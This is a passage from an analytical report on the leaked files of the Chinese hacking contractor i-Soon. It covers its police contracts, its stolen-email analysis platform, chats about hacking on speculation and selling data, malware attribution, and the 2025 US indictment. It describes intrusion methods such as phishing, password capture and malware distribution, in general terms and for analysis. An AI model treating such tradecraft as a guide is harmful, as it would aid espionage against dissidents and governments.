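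The draft with the Bayingol police shows what a bureau in Xinjiang might have wanted. i-Soon was to hack the email accounts of Uyghurs living abroad and of their families at home, and to obtain databases from airlines and phone companies in Macau, Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan that the emigrants might have used. Gatewatcher, another security company, treats the document as an agreement that proves i-Soon's close ties to the Chinese state, but HarfangLab calls it a cooperation proposal. The leaked copy is good evidence of what i-Soon was prepared to do for the police in Xinjiang, but it is unsigned and undated, so it is weak evidence that the police paid for it.

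### Contracts without a secrecy label

Defense One reports that almost none of the contracts in the client table are marked classified, but it doesn't give an exact number. If this is the same ledger that KELA counted, well over 100 of its 120 contracts had no such marking.

Defense One suggests that contracts to break into foreign governments' computers may have been left unclassified because a company can hire people for unclassified work without waiting for the security clearances that the government would demand of its own employees. A clerk or auditor who saw only a contract's title might also not have known what the bureau was buying. The BfV found that a "Network Technology Service Contract" was for obtaining various email accounts, that a "Technical Cooperation Agreement" probably meant a hacking job, and that an "Overseas Data Inquiry" probably meant an operation abroad.

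i-Soon may also have kept its secret contracts somewhere else. It had the qualifications for classified work and a list of employees cleared to do it, so it presumably did some. The near absence of classified contracts from this table therefore doesn't show that the company had almost none.

Under the unclassified contracts, employees could work on a foreign ministry's stolen emails without a government security check, and the company may have had no formal duty to store the emails as state secrets. The Chinese state may therefore have had little say over the emails before they reached a bureau, even if it regarded them as valuable intelligence afterwards.

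### A contract worth $22,800

In one small contract, i-Soon sold the Shaanxi Xianxiang Network Technology Company a "data acquisition service" for $22,800.

Given how i-Soon titled its other contracts, this could well have meant stolen data. But the data could also have been legal, or at least have come from within China. i-Soon had a product that gathered personal information from Chinese social media, and a technology company might have wanted that for one of its own clients.

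Either way, the company in Shaanxi was probably not the final user. Defense One suggests that i-Soon may have become a supplier to contractors favoured by their local police. Contracts in this industry often went through subcontractors and other third parties, according to The Record, and i-Soon's books list the contract partner and the end user separately. If a police bureau was the end user here, the Shaanxi company could have combined the data with its own products, added analysis and charged more than it had paid.

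The bureau would then have had the data, and both companies could have had it too. A promise from i-Soon to delete its copy would not have affected the copy in Shaanxi, and the bureau might not have known that i-Soon was involved.

### The email analysis platform

Of i-Soon's products, the "Email Analysis Intelligence Decision Making Platform" best shows where stolen data ended up. Customers loaded emails that had already been stolen into the platform, which displayed them much as the victim would have seen them in an inbox. Analysts could search the text of every message, and the software looked for sensitive words such as "password". It also worked out who wrote to whom and listed everyone it found, with details such as name, gender, age and nationality, so a bureau could use one stolen mailbox to find more people to target.

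If the customer had a victim's login details, the platform could keep collecting new messages until the victim changed the password. i-Soon also advertised "deep learning", a type of AI based on neural networks, for sorting the emails and extracting information from them. HarfangLab had only screenshots and sales documents, so it had to guess exactly what the AI did.

i-Soon sold the platform in two forms, as a hosted service and as software that ran on the customer's own premises. HarfangLab doesn't report any terms for storing or deleting the emails, but the way such software normally works has some fairly clear implications for who could hold a copy.

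With the hosted service, the emails would have been on servers that i-Soon ran or rented, where the customer could read them or download a copy. i-Soon could have cut off a customer who stopped paying. It could also have given a second customer access to the same mailbox without telling the first. HarfangLab reports no case of this, but the first customer would have found it very hard to detect.

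A bureau that installed the platform on its own premises had much more control. It had its own copy, decided which officers could read it and didn't depend on i-Soon staying in business. i-Soon could no longer delete that copy, and Beijing could do so only through the bureau.

But i-Soon may still have had the emails after installation. HarfangLab believes i-Soon used these products on data it had stolen itself and also sold them to customers who ran their own operations. If the bureau's officers had stolen the emails, i-Soon might never have had a copy, unless it kept a way to connect to the system for maintenance. If i-Soon's hackers had stolen them, the company had the emails first and would still have had them after delivering a copy to the bureau. The same would have been true under the Haikou contract, wherever the police kept their copy.

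HarfangLab also concludes from the platform that i-Soon's main difficulty was processing stolen data rather than stealing it. It reasons that nobody builds such a system unless they have more data than their analysts can reasonably handle. It found that the catalogue consisted mostly of platforms for sorting, searching and displaying information, though it had expected one full of malware and software flaws.

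The size of the catalogue exaggerates this a little. HarfangLab suspects that several of the platforms were the same software, renamed and repackaged for different kinds of customer. The products also reflect only what i-Soon thought customers needed, and it may have been wrong. Some bureaus might have wanted the software because they had few skilled analysts, even if they didn't have much data. Still, the BfV found from the chats that i-Soon had trouble finding buyers for stolen data, as one would expect if customers already had more than they could read.

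A glut would help explain why data from a government ministry sold for so little. The unread data could still do harm, because emails are cheap to store and a bureau that can't get through a mailbox this year can keep it until it has better software. HarfangLab had little doubt that future versions of the platform would use large language models, which can read and summarise far more text than a team of analysts.

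## Internal messages: hacking first and finding a buyer afterwards

A contract entry can list the buyer and the price, but it seldom shows whether i-Soon stole the data before or after the buyer asked for it. The company's chats are the best evidence of the order. KELA counted 37 records of conversations, including one between the founders, Wu Haibo and Chen Cheng, from August 2020 to August 2022.

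HarfangLab found several cases of speculative hacking in these records. Analysts have translated the chats in fragments, so readers have to piece together several deals to follow a sale from start to finish.

### Choosing a target

i-Soon often had a type of buyer in mind before it had a buyer. Kang and Soo found that it looked for databases it expected to sell well to particular customers, such as Vietnamese traffic data for Yunnan, a province on the Vietnamese border, and data on exiled Tibetans for the regional government of Tibet.

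Employees also discussed what sold well. "Military and diplomatic targets are good to sell," one of them wrote on 5 July 2022, according to SpyTalk's *Huge China Data Dump Disappears*. HarfangLab found an internal document in which i-Soon planned to develop access in Afghanistan, Syria, Uzbekistan and Iran that year.

These guesses were well informed. Customers periodically sent i-Soon lists of organisations they wanted it to hack, according to Krebs on Security. A bureau that asked for one ministry's emails might well want another's.

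### Getting in

HarfangLab calls i-Soon's methods crude and says the company relied mainly on phishing, tricking people into giving up their passwords or opening malware. Phishing costs little apart from staff time, and i-Soon was already paying its staff, so it risked fairly little money by breaking in before it had a customer.

The BfV thinks i-Soon also obtained login details on the black market, and cites a chat about the rising price of logins for the FBI's networks. The BfV doesn't report that i-Soon bought those logins or that they worked. If i-Soon did buy access this way, at least the seller already had it too.

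i-Soon sometimes hacked organisations by mistake. Krebs on Security describes a chat in which an employee tells their boss that they have just hacked a university on a customer's latest list, and the boss replies that the university isn't on it. i-Soon then had access that nobody had ordered. Offering it to another customer would have cost almost nothing, although Krebs doesn't report what the company did with it.

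### Taking a sample

After breaking in, i-Soon copied a few documents to show customers. The BfV found from the chats that customers evaluated these samples before deciding whether to buy. i-Soon supplied the complete data set if they approved and looked for other data if they refused.

Samples helped customers who knew little about hacking. People in the industry told the Associated Press that most Chinese officials lack the technical knowledge to check a contractor's claims. A police officer who couldn't judge whether a break-in was real could still read ten stolen emails and decide whether they were interesting. But i-Soon chose the emails, so the rest of the mailbox may have been less interesting.

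Customers also asked for samples. In a chat of 8 June 2022, one customer wanted a "small sample" of messages from Vietnam Television, found by searching for words including "intelligence", "China" and "USA".

The 459 gigabytes of road data from Taiwan were only a sample, according to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024), and the sample from the Kazakh phone company was larger. i-Soon is very unlikely to have sent that much to every possible buyer. The figures may instead record how much it had copied by a certain date, with customers seeing only part of it. A bureau that did receive all of the Taiwanese data would have had a substantial intelligence collection before paying for anything.

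### Finding a buyer

In December 2021, i-Soon claimed to have broken into the internal network of the Tibetan government in exile. According to The Day, this set off a frantic search for a customer, and the company found an interested one 37 minutes later. That speed suggests its salespeople had a good idea of whom to ask. The Day doesn't say whether the client bought anything.

i-Soon also tried to sell what it had to customers who wanted something else. When a state security bureau in southern China asked if the company had much on Hong Kong, an employee suggested emails from Malaysia. A firm that hacked only to order would have offered to go after targets in Hong Kong. This employee was trying to sell from stock.

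Stolen data that nobody bought could still help i-Soon market itself. HarfangLab found that the company gave potential customers examples of organisations it had hacked. Each new victim made its sales pitch slightly stronger, which was another reason to hack without an order.

### Haggling

The fullest translated negotiation concerns data from Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general of NATO. In the version that Risky Business published, one person reports that the customers "looked at the sample but are not interested". The seller says they are "really short of money" and offers a lower price. The first person replies that "what you consider valuable may not be considered valuable by others".

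The Record translated the exchange differently. In its version the client "had already tried NATO before", and the two employees seem to be deciding whether NATO is worth hacking. The Risky Business reading is more convincing, because someone who offers a discount normally has something to sell, and the BfV also treats the chat as a failed sale. But the source of the data is unclear. The Day notes that it might have come from public sources, in which case the customers were right to turn it down.

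Some negotiations were also over monthly fees. In the chat of 5 July 2022, two people at i-Soon complained that prospective clients were offering only 70,000 to 80,000 yuan a month (about $9,700 to $11,100) for hacking work. i-Soon wanted 100,000 yuan, and they said it couldn't make a profit on less. Yet 75,000 yuan would have paid about ten technical employees at the salaries in the leak. Perhaps the work needed a large team, much of the money went on servers and entertaining officials, or the two were exaggerating.

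AFP's *Hackers for sale* (2024) reports that a client requested exclusive access to several offices in an unnamed country, including those of the prime minister and the foreign secretary. A client would only ask for this if it suspected that the supplier might sell the same access to someone else. AFP doesn't report whether i-Soon agreed, but if it did, the client would have had to trust i-Soon to keep its word.

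### Delivering the access or keeping it

i-Soon could hand over access very quickly. On 13 June 2022, in a chat published by Unit 42, an employee passed on a request from someone in Yangzhou, a city in Jiangsu province, for a connection to an individual's computer. "Can you give it now?" the employee asked. A colleague replied 63 seconds later with a server address, a username and a password. The person in Yangzhou may have been a customer or simply a colleague who was working there.

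If nobody wanted to buy access to a network, i-Soon might have left malware dormant there in the hope of finding a customer later. HarfangLab says some conversations hint at this, but it doesn't identify a network where it happened, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for samples.

i-Soon could also lose access before it found a buyer. Its employees admitted in the chats that they had lost access to some of the data from government agencies in Myanmar and South Korea, according to AFP. AFP doesn't say whether the company had sold any of the data first. The risk of losing access would explain why the staff hurried to find a buyer for the Tibetan network.

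Some information also loses its value quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that one operation in the leak tried to find out how many COVID-19 cases Taiwan's health ministry had recorded in early 2021. A few months later, that number would have been nearly worthless to an intelligence officer. Mailboxes and databases of personal information keep their value for longer, so they were better suited to speculative hacking.

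### Sales that went wrong

The Day found that clients were regularly unimpressed with what i-Soon had stolen, and that some local authorities complained about poor intelligence. i-Soon also repeatedly failed to steal data from government agencies.

In the leaked files, i-Soon's sales staff reported that dissatisfied customers were slow to pay, which suggests that the company sometimes delivered data before it had been paid in full. It could not take back emails from a customer who then wouldn't pay. In June 2022 an employee who admitted to being drunk wrote that they wanted to get out of the police business that year, because it brought too much heartache and still no money.

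Another contractor could also get to a target first, as the note about Britain's foreign ministry suggests. HarfangLab couldn't explain why there were so many British names in the leak, but guessed that one customer might have been particularly interested in Britain. SpyTalk found support for this guess in chats from April and May 2022 about an invitation to bid. The client, in Chongqing, a large city in southwest China, wanted results on a list of British targets within two weeks.

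A chat described by Risky Business suggests that Chinese agencies sent lists of targets to several contractors. The note about the foreign ministry might therefore mean that a competitor had claimed the ministry, whether or not it had broken in. i-Soon seems to have been commissioned to hack the British targets, so it could find out which ones were already claimed before starting work. A company that hacked without an order might learn only afterwards that its customer already had the data.

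### How many pitches ended in a sale

The chats are good evidence of what i-Soon's employees intended and how they normally tried to sell, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeeded. Two people who agreed a price over dinner had no need to discuss it on WeChat, and a chat that ends with an interested client may or may not have led to a sale.

The leaker's choice of chats could also make i-Soon look less successful than it was. According to The Day, the leaker accused the company of using low-quality products to "dupe" its government clients, and labelled some of the chats as workers' complaints. Someone making that argument would naturally choose chats about angry employees and failed sales over chats about satisfied customers.

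i-Soon may have obtained the Vietnamese traffic data before it had a buyer and then sold it. The company thought Yunnan would want the data, and the local government that paid for access to the Vietnamese traffic police website was in southwest China, where Yunnan is. Even if this was the same deal, officials in Yunnan may have asked for the data first.

i-Soon's contract books confirm that customers did buy stolen data. The BfV found entries titled "Data Purchase Contract", which it takes to mean that the customer was acquiring data on a specific target. The title doesn't say whether i-Soon already had the data when the customer signed. An analyst could test this by matching dates, because a sample mentioned in a chat several weeks before a contract for the same victim would be strong evidence of a speculative sale. Analysts don't seem to have published such a comparison.

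### Why i-Soon worked this way

i-Soon needed money. It was making a loss and falling behind on payments to its subcontractors, and police forces cut their spending when the pandemic hurt China's economy. "The government has no money," Chen Cheng wrote in 2020. i-Soon still had to pay its hackers when commissions dried up, and hacking without an order gave them something to do that might bring in some revenue.

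Most of the dated chats about speculative sales were sent during these lean years, between December 2021 and July 2022. Prosecutors also date the theft from the New York State Assembly to July 2022. Speculative hacking may have been less common when i-Soon had plenty of commissions, or analysts may have fewer chats from earlier years.

The number of possible buyers also made speculative hacking less risky. Mei Danowski told The Record that i-Soon looked for business from provincial governments down to "third-tier cities", meaning smaller and poorer ones. The Day found hundreds of police deals, worth between $1,400 and $800,000. That count is hard to reconcile with the 120 contracts in KELA's ledger, but by either figure i-Soon had many customers.

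Low pay kept the cost of failure down. Most staff in two of i-Soon's technical teams earned between 5,600 and 9,000 yuan a month (roughly $800 to $1,250) in 2022, according to Kang and Soo. Most employees had gone to vocational schools and didn't have an undergraduate degree. AFP quotes a staff member who complained that instead of giving the team a raise, the boss had bought a car for more than a million yuan, which is about 12 years' pay for someone earning 7,000 yuan a month.

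Wu liked to present himself as a patriot, but in private he wrote, "If you don't make money, being famous is useless."

Making money depended heavily on personal relationships. i-Soon's executives took officials out to dinner and late-night drinks, and shared notes on which officials liked red wine. They also paid "introduction fees" to people who brought in business. One man received tens of thousands of yuan for arranging a 285,000-yuan contract with police in Hebei province, probably at least 7% of its value. Chen also suggested treating him to an evening of karaoke with women.

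i-Soon may have bribed police officers too. AFP describes a chat in which salesmen planned to pay kickbacks to people involved in a sale to the police. It mentions only the plan, so the money may never have changed hands. An officer who expected a share of the price would have had a reason to approve data that the bureau hardly needed. A completed sale is therefore not always good evidence that the data was useful.

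i-Soon also conspired with competitors to rig the bidding for government contracts, according to Kang and Soo. This complicates Dakota Cary's argument that fierce competition explains the low prices, since companies usually rig bids to keep prices up. Perhaps they did so for formal tenders and still undercut one another on small, informal jobs.

### Secrecy rules and everyday practice

On paper, the state could trust i-Soon with secrets. Danowski told Krebs on Security that the company had the highest secrecy classification available to a company the state doesn't own. According to the BfV, i-Soon also had a confidentiality office and a list of cleared employees with each person's classification level. Employees on the list had to report any family or contacts overseas.

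The list covered 11 divisions, including sales, finance, human resources and administration as well as the hackers. Some of these people would have needed to know about classified contracts to do their jobs, but a list this broad could do little to keep secrets within a small group.

i-Soon's everyday security was lax. When the Associated Press went to its offices in Chengdu in February 2024, it found them open to the public with minimal security. Posters on the walls reminded employees that keeping the secrets of the country and the Communist Party was every citizen's duty. Executives often communicated on WeChat, which lacks end-to-end encryption, so the company that runs the app can in principle read the messages. HarfangLab found that employees used messaging apps to discuss or approve attacks and mentioned victims by name.

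i-Soon's employees also shared passwords in their chats. The password one employee sent in response to the request from Yangzhou was a single digit repeated eight times. In January 2023, another chat shows an employee sending a colleague a web address and login details for a trial version of a Microsoft hacking tool. Such carelessness helped Recorded Future link i-Soon to earlier hacking campaigns.

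Wu didn't seem worried about exposure. In July 2022 an executive asked him whether the United States was watching the company closely. "Not bothered," he replied, and added that it was only a matter of time. Danowski told the Associated Press that many standards in China are "just for show", but she thought the police cared more about results than about i-Soon's sloppiness.

The formal rules probably did little to limit who held the stolen data, because the ones the BfV describes deal with people rather than data. Checking an employee's relatives might keep out someone whom a foreign intelligence service could pressure, but it wouldn't stop a cleared salesman from sending a stolen document to six police bureaus. The BfV mentions no register of copies and no duty to delete a sample after a customer turned it down.

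Speculative selling made this problem worse, because i-Soon had to show data to people who hadn't agreed to buy it. A bureau that rejected a sample could keep the documents, and i-Soon would have had no contract requiring the bureau to protect them.

i-Soon did have some tools for keeping track of its data. Kwiatkowski notes that all of its products had features for logging and auditing what users did. If the company used these products on its own stolen data, as HarfangLab believes, managers could have checked which employees had opened a mailbox. They couldn't have followed the emails any further once someone had sent them over WeChat or copied them to a disk.

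The leak contains very little stolen data, which is some evidence that i-Soon protected that data better than its other files. Perhaps the company kept it on a separate system that the leaker couldn't reach. Or the leaker may have taken the data and chosen not to publish it, in which case an unidentified person may still have a copy.

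## Malware and server records: what outside investigators could confirm

The leaked chats and contracts describe the hacking only from i-Soon's side. Several security firms had already observed some of the same break-ins from the victims' side and named the groups they thought were responsible. After the leak, they could check whether i-Soon's servers, malware and victims matched those of a group they knew. Malware and server records can show that a break-in happened and when, but they seldom show whether anyone paid for it, or who.

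### How researchers tie a company to a break-in

Malware on a victim's computer usually contacts a server that the hackers control, to receive orders and send back data. Researchers record the server's IP address and the domain names that point to it. If an i-Soon employee mentions the same server in a chat, the company probably had some connection to the break-in. But hackers often rent servers, and a hosting company can later give the same address to someone else. A match is much stronger evidence if i-Soon and the malware used the server during the same period.

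Unusual malware is a good clue to who carried out an attack only until the team that has it shares or sells it. Location narrows the search but may not identify the company responsible, since i-Soon's hackers and those of its competitor Chengdu 404 both worked in Chengdu.

Shared victims can also mislead investigators, because Chinese agencies seem to have sent the same target lists to several contractors. i-Soon apparently expected to run into other hackers. Its operations platform included a tool for examining malware, and HarfangLab thinks i-Soon may have used it partly to study programs that rivals had left on the same victim's machines.

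### One group with three names

Three security firms linked i-Soon to largely the same group of hackers. ESET calls the group FishMonger in *Operation FishMedley*, Trend Micro calls it Earth Lusca in *Earth Lusca Uses Geopolitical Lure to Target Taiwan*, and Recorded Future calls it RedHotel.

The best match involves Nepal Telecom, the national phone company. The leaked files refer to data that i-Soon took from it in May 2021. That same month, Recorded Future saw what was probably stolen data going from the company to a RedHotel server, and it reported this before the leak. Another contractor might have been in the same network, but each further match makes coincidence less likely. Recorded Future also found signs of RedHotel at Cambodia's finance ministry and Turkey's scientific research council, both of which appear in the leak.

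Some of the other overlaps are weaker. For phone companies in Myanmar, Malaysia and the Philippines, Recorded Future had found web addresses that RedHotel set up to imitate the companies' own, but had not seen the group break in.

i-Soon's location also fits that of RedHotel, which Recorded Future had placed in Chengdu before the leak. According to the leaked files, 122 of i-Soon's 159 employees were based there, including all the technical staff.

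Trend Micro was more cautious. It found overlaps in victims, malware and location, and wrote that these suggested "at the very least, a significant connection". HarfangLab overstates this finding when it reports that Trend Micro attributed Earth Lusca's activities to i-Soon. Trend Micro also noticed that Earth Lusca loaded its malware using a legitimate program from Qihoo, a Chinese antivirus company that had invested in i-Soon. That is weak evidence, since other hackers could have used the same program.

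Stolen data can also help a contractor break into other networks, even if no intelligence bureau wants to buy it. In the Earth Lusca campaign that Trend Micro was studying, from December 2023 and January 2024, the hackers baited their malware with documents by specialists on relations between China and Taiwan. Trend Micro couldn't find the documents online and suspects that the hackers had stolen them from the specialists or their employers.

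ESET went furthest and concluded that FishMonger is a team within i-Soon. It says it reached this conclusion independently of the US indictment. In a press release, ESET (2025) added that it had described closely related attacks in a private report in early 2023, a year before the leak, so the leaked files can't have influenced its original account.

The group's victims were a less reliable guide to its customers. Secureworks' *ShadowPad Malware Analysis* inferred from the targets of BRONZE UNIVERSITY, another name for the group, that it was affiliated with the MSS. i-Soon did sell to the MSS, but most of the contracts in the leak were with the police.

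The New York State Assembly may also have been one of RedHotel's victims. Recorded Future's *RedHotel*, published before the indictment, reports that the group compromised a US state legislature in 2022. Prosecutors say i-Soon stole the Assembly's emails that same year. If it was the same break-in, outsiders had noticed the theft without knowing that i-Soon was trying to sell the emails.

### ESET's seven victims

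ESET grouped seven break-ins from 2022 under the name Operation FishMedley. It doesn't name the victims.

| Month in 2022 | Country | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| January | Taiwan | Government organisation |
| January | Hungary | Catholic organisation |
| February | Turkey | Unknown |
| March | Thailand | Government organisation |
| April | United States | Catholic charity working worldwide |
| June | United States | Non-governmental organisation active mainly in Asia |
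| October | France | Geopolitical think tank |

ESET observes that most of these victims were of obvious interest to the Chinese government. A contractor hacking on speculation would also look for such victims, so this doesn't show that a bureau ordered the break-ins. The dates overlap with the lean period when i-Soon's staff were offering stolen data to potential buyers.

ESET couldn't tell how the hackers first got in. In most cases they already seemed to have administrator access to the victim's network. At the Thai organisation, they used a management console to install malware on other machines and stored some of it on one of the victim's web servers.

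Two of the tools ESET found are also relevant to what a contractor could sell. One recorded new passwords when users changed them, so someone selling access could have passed them on to buyers. The other moved files to and from Dropbox. ESET thinks the hackers probably used it to take data out, in which case a Dropbox account would have held a copy, at least for a while. ESET found no information about the account.

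### The attacks on Tibetans

In 2019 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a campaign to infect Tibetans' phones. It named the attackers POISON CARP. According to SecurityWeek, senior members of Tibetan groups had begun receiving suspicious WhatsApp messages in November 2018. Links in the messages could infect a phone with a single tap.

The leaked January 2023 chat about the trial Microsoft tool would be fairly weak evidence by itself that i-Soon was connected to the campaign. The chat mentions a server that a web address from Citizen Lab's report had once pointed to. Unit 42 found that the address pointed there between August 2021 and July 2022. That period began almost two years after Citizen Lab published its findings and ended six months before the chat.

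An older match is stronger evidence. When Citizen Lab published its report, the same web address pointed to a different server, which also hosted an address containing i-Soon's name. Recorded Future found that this second address was registered to Zheng Huadong, and the leaked files identify a senior i-Soon executive of that name. Anyone can register a web address under a false name, but a forger would have had to pick i-Soon and one of its executives years before the leak made either well known.

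The phone malware is weaker evidence of who was behind the attacks. SecurityWeek reports that the iPhone spyware was also found in attacks on Uyghurs, which researchers often attribute to the same group. Recorded Future says there were probably two groups that got their tools from the same supplier.

### Why groups and companies don't match

Recorded Future ties i-Soon to a third kind of hacking, the mass theft of passwords by a group it calls RedAlpha. In 2018 an i-Soon web address shared a server with addresses that led to RedAlpha's phishing sites. Someone using the name Liang Guodong had registered several of RedAlpha's sites, and in 2011 i-Soon's website linked to only two outside pages, Chen Cheng's blog and Liang's. A person of the same name later invested in a company founded by Wu Haibo. That company had the same address as i-Soon's Chengdu office and owned 6.45% of i-Soon.

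Before the leak, researchers treated RedHotel, RedAlpha and POISON CARP as separate groups because they worked so differently. RedHotel broke into networks, RedAlpha stole passwords in bulk and POISON CARP infected phones. Recorded Future now thinks they were probably specialised teams in one company.

Investigators have also linked a single group, RedAlpha, to both i-Soon and another company. In 2022 Recorded Future connected it with Nanjing Qinglan, whose name appeared in the registration of several of the group's web addresses, according to Security Affairs' *China-linked RedAlpha behind multi-year credential theft campaign*. The two companies may have worked together, one may have subcontracted to the other, people may have moved between them, or one of the links may be wrong. Recorded Future was at least right about the type of organisation, as it already thought RedAlpha was probably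 made up of contractors, according to Industrial Cyber's *RedAlpha carries out multi-year credential theft campaign targeting human rights groups*.

In 2022 hackers tampered with the installer for customer-service chat software made by Comm100, a Canadian company, so that Comm100's customers would install malware along with it. Analysts attributed the attack to another group, Jackpot Panda, according to KELA. In the June 2022 chat about a connection for someone in Yangzhou, the i-Soon employee who sent the login also said "this server is ours". Four days later the server was distributing malware that tried to contact a web domain also used in the Comm100 attack.

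Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that hackers within i-Soon were involved. That level of confidence seems about right. The dates are close, but the chat describes the server as a proxy (a machine that relays other people's traffic), so i-Soon might have been running it for a customer.

### The exposed servers

Researchers came closest to the hackers' own working records when mistakes by the attackers let Trend Micro retrieve malware, settings and log files from the servers of a group it calls Earth Krahang. The company describes this in *Earth Krahang Exploits Intergovernmental Trust to Launch Cross-Government Attacks*.

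With these files and its own monitoring, Trend Micro identified about 70 victims in 23 countries, including at least 48 government organisations, ten of them foreign ministries or departments. It also used logs to identify 116 targets in 35 countries, but could not confirm that all of the targets were victims. Few of the other sources record both attempted and successful hacks so directly.

i-Soon's ownership of the servers is less certain. Earth Krahang had its own servers and first-stage malware, but later in its attacks it downloaded malware from servers that Trend Micro attributes to Earth Lusca. Trend Micro says the two groups could be separate i-Soon teams and points out that the leak describes two subgroups of hackers. HarfangLab counted three penetration teams, however, which makes the match less exact. Earth Krahang's connection to i-Soon is therefore weaker than RedHotel's.

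The hackers often used one government's systems to attack another government. They sent malware from officials' real email accounts and stored it on official websites, where it looked less suspicious. In one case they used a single hacked mailbox to send an infected attachment to 796 addresses in the same government organisation. A contractor would have good reason to keep its access to a mailbox after selling the emails, since it could also use the mailbox to attack others.

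Anyone else who noticed the hackers' mistakes could have copied the malware and logs from the servers, and the hackers might not have known how many people had them. Trend Micro doesn't report finding victims' stolen data on the servers.

Earth Krahang remained active in 2026. According to TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), it used generative AI to improve a published method of attacking WordPress websites and installed an AI coding tool on one of its control servers. If it is an i-Soon team, it kept operating after the leak, the US charges and at least the first round of sanctions.

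### How ShadowPad and Winnti spread

ShadowPad is a backdoor, a program that lets hackers control someone else's computer remotely. It appeared in 2015, and many Chinese hacking groups have since used it, which makes it the best-observed case of a valuable tool circulating among them.

In *ShadowPad*, a 2021 study for SentinelOne, Hsieh and Chen examined an early copy of the program that operators used to control infected machines. ShadowPad, the malware on those machines, gains its abilities from plug-ins. Only the developer could choose which plug-ins came built in or add controls for new ones. Most of about a hundred samples had fewer than nine plug-ins, enough to install ShadowPad and contact a server but little else. Hsieh and Chen concluded that the seller probably charged for each extra plug-in.

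At first the seller therefore had some control over what customers could do. Hsieh and Chen suspect that ShadowPad's developers were a programmer known as "whg", who wrote an earlier backdoor called PlugX, and an associate known as "Rose". Both had sold malware since the early 2000s, and Rose had worked with one of the people behind Chengdu 404. Secureworks suggests that Chengdu 404 itself may have developed it.

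Researchers disagree about when ShadowPad spread. Secureworks thinks a single group used it until about 2019, when its developers shared it with groups linked to the MSS and the PLA. Secureworks matched some of the later attacks to three of the PLA's regional commands, mainly based on which countries the hackers targeted. Recorded Future says several groups had the malware from at least 2015. Hsieh and Chen identified at least five sets of users, and by March 2024 Recorded Future was tracking more than 13 groups that used it.

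These are minimum figures, because researchers can identify a group that has ShadowPad only when it uses the program on a victim they can observe. Stolen model weights would be even harder to trace, since whoever held them could run them on their own computers without ever putting a copy on a victim's network.

i-Soon was probably one of the sellers. Its user manual for a Windows backdoor contains screenshots with settings that match ShadowPad's. One shows a server that SentinelOne had separately listed as controlling ShadowPad. Another appears to show test infections, including one at a Chengdu address that had once hosted a site with Chen Cheng's nickname in its name. This is good evidence that i-Soon had the program and ran it.

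The company may also have improved ShadowPad. Recorded Future thinks i-Soon probably developed ScatterBee, a wrapper that disguises the malware, because RedHotel was the wrapper's main user. ESET found ShadowPad in the same wrapper during Operation FishMedley. HarfangLab suggests i-Soon could have created ShadowPad itself, but the evidence for that is weaker. Unit 42 wouldn't say whether the company developed, resold or only used the tools in its manuals.

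If i-Soon supplied source code with the backdoor, as its sales documents suggest it might have, the original seller would have lost control of the backdoor at that point. HarfangLab thinks this could explain why so many variants exist. However, none of these researchers reports a contract or price for a ShadowPad sale, and Hsieh and Chen acknowledge that some users may have had a cracked copy.

Winnti, an older backdoor, spread similarly. Recorded Future says Chinese groups have shared it privately since early 2013. US prosecutors had charged Chengdu 404 employees in a case involving "Treadstone", a program for controlling Winnti. They said that only a small group of hackers used Winnti at the time. The name Treadstone also appears on the control panel in i-Soon's manual for Linux malware.

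It is unclear whether i-Soon got the malware from Chengdu 404 or the other way around. Unit 42 suggests that i-Soon may have built Treadstone, citing Chengdu 404's later lawsuit against it over a software development contract. HarfangLab thinks i-Soon bought its Linux malware from partners, possibly including Chengdu 404, and cites a chat in which someone at i-Soon says the company has none of its own. The two firms were close. They had agreed not to poach each other's staff, and after the US exposed Chengdu 404, i-Soon's managers checked whether anything connected their company to it.

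Sharing malware saved hacking groups money. Hsieh and Chen found that some groups stopped developing their own backdoors once they had ShadowPad. ESET thinks several Chinese groups may now also share another backdoor, SodaMaster. APT10 was the first group known to have it, and ESET found SodaMaster at four of the seven FishMedley victims.

ShadowPad's owners seem to have chosen to distribute it, so its history shows more about how useful files spread among contractors than about how contractors would treat a stolen secret. Hackers have also used it outside ordinary espionage. After two cases in Europe in November 2024, Trend Micro looked for similar attacks and found 21 targeted companies in 15 countries. At some of these companies, the hackers had also installed ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

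## The 2025 US indictments: speculative theft and sales to several agencies

Technical records can place i-Soon's hackers inside a victim's network, but they seldom show who asked for the break-in or who received the stolen emails. On 5 March 2025, the US Department of Justice unsealed a New York indictment of ten people that addresses both questions. Prosecutors allege that Chinese police officers ordered some of the hacking and that i-Soon did some of it on its own initiative. They also allege that data from one newspaper executive's mailbox went to both the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security.

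No court has tested these claims. A grand jury approved the charges, but grand juries normally hear only the prosecution's evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release from the same day, *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, describes the charges as "merely accusations".

### The New York charges

The case number, 24 Cr. 687, dates the indictment to 2024, so it stayed sealed for at least two months. Eight of the defendants worked for i-Soon, including Wu Haibo, Chen Cheng and the sales director, Wang Zhe, as well as technical managers and hackers. The other two, Wang Liyu of Chengdu and Sheng Jing of Shenzhen, were MPS officers. Prosecutors did not charge anyone from the MSS, although they describe it as a customer throughout.

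All ten face the same two counts. Conspiracy to commit computer intrusions carries a maximum sentence of five years, and conspiracy to commit wire fraud carries up to 20. The wire fraud count mostly concerns tricking people into giving up control of their email accounts. Prosecutors can prove a conspiracy without proving that any particular theft ended in a sale, which may be why the indictment often leaves out whether anyone paid.

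Prosecutors say i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, so it may have had more than one customer in some places, perhaps the local police and the local intelligence office. The Record's *US charges Chinese nationals in cyberattacks on Treasury, dissidents and more* reports that i-Soon often tried to sell stolen information to the 43 bureaus. The indictment is less specific, and some of the bureaus may have bought only software or training.

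i-Soon charged the two ministries between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each mailbox it successfully hacked, and more if they wanted an analysis of the contents. Prosecutors apply this range to the whole period from 2016 to 2023. They don't give a price for any named victim, so it is impossible to tell from the indictment whether a diplomat's mailbox cost more than a dissident's.

Some of the evidence may come from the leak. The indictment includes pictures of i-Soon's products and describes much the same catalogue as the leaked sales documents. But Tucker and Kang note that the leaked files contained little about hacking in the United States, so prosecutors must have had other sources for most of the American cases.

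### Who asked for the hacking

The table sorts the incidents by the indictment's account of how each one began, since prosecutors don't label each one as commissioned or speculative. An incident counts as commissioned if an agency ordered the hacking or took part in it, and as speculative if i-Soon's people looked for a buyer for data or access that they or an associate had obtained. The rest are unclear.

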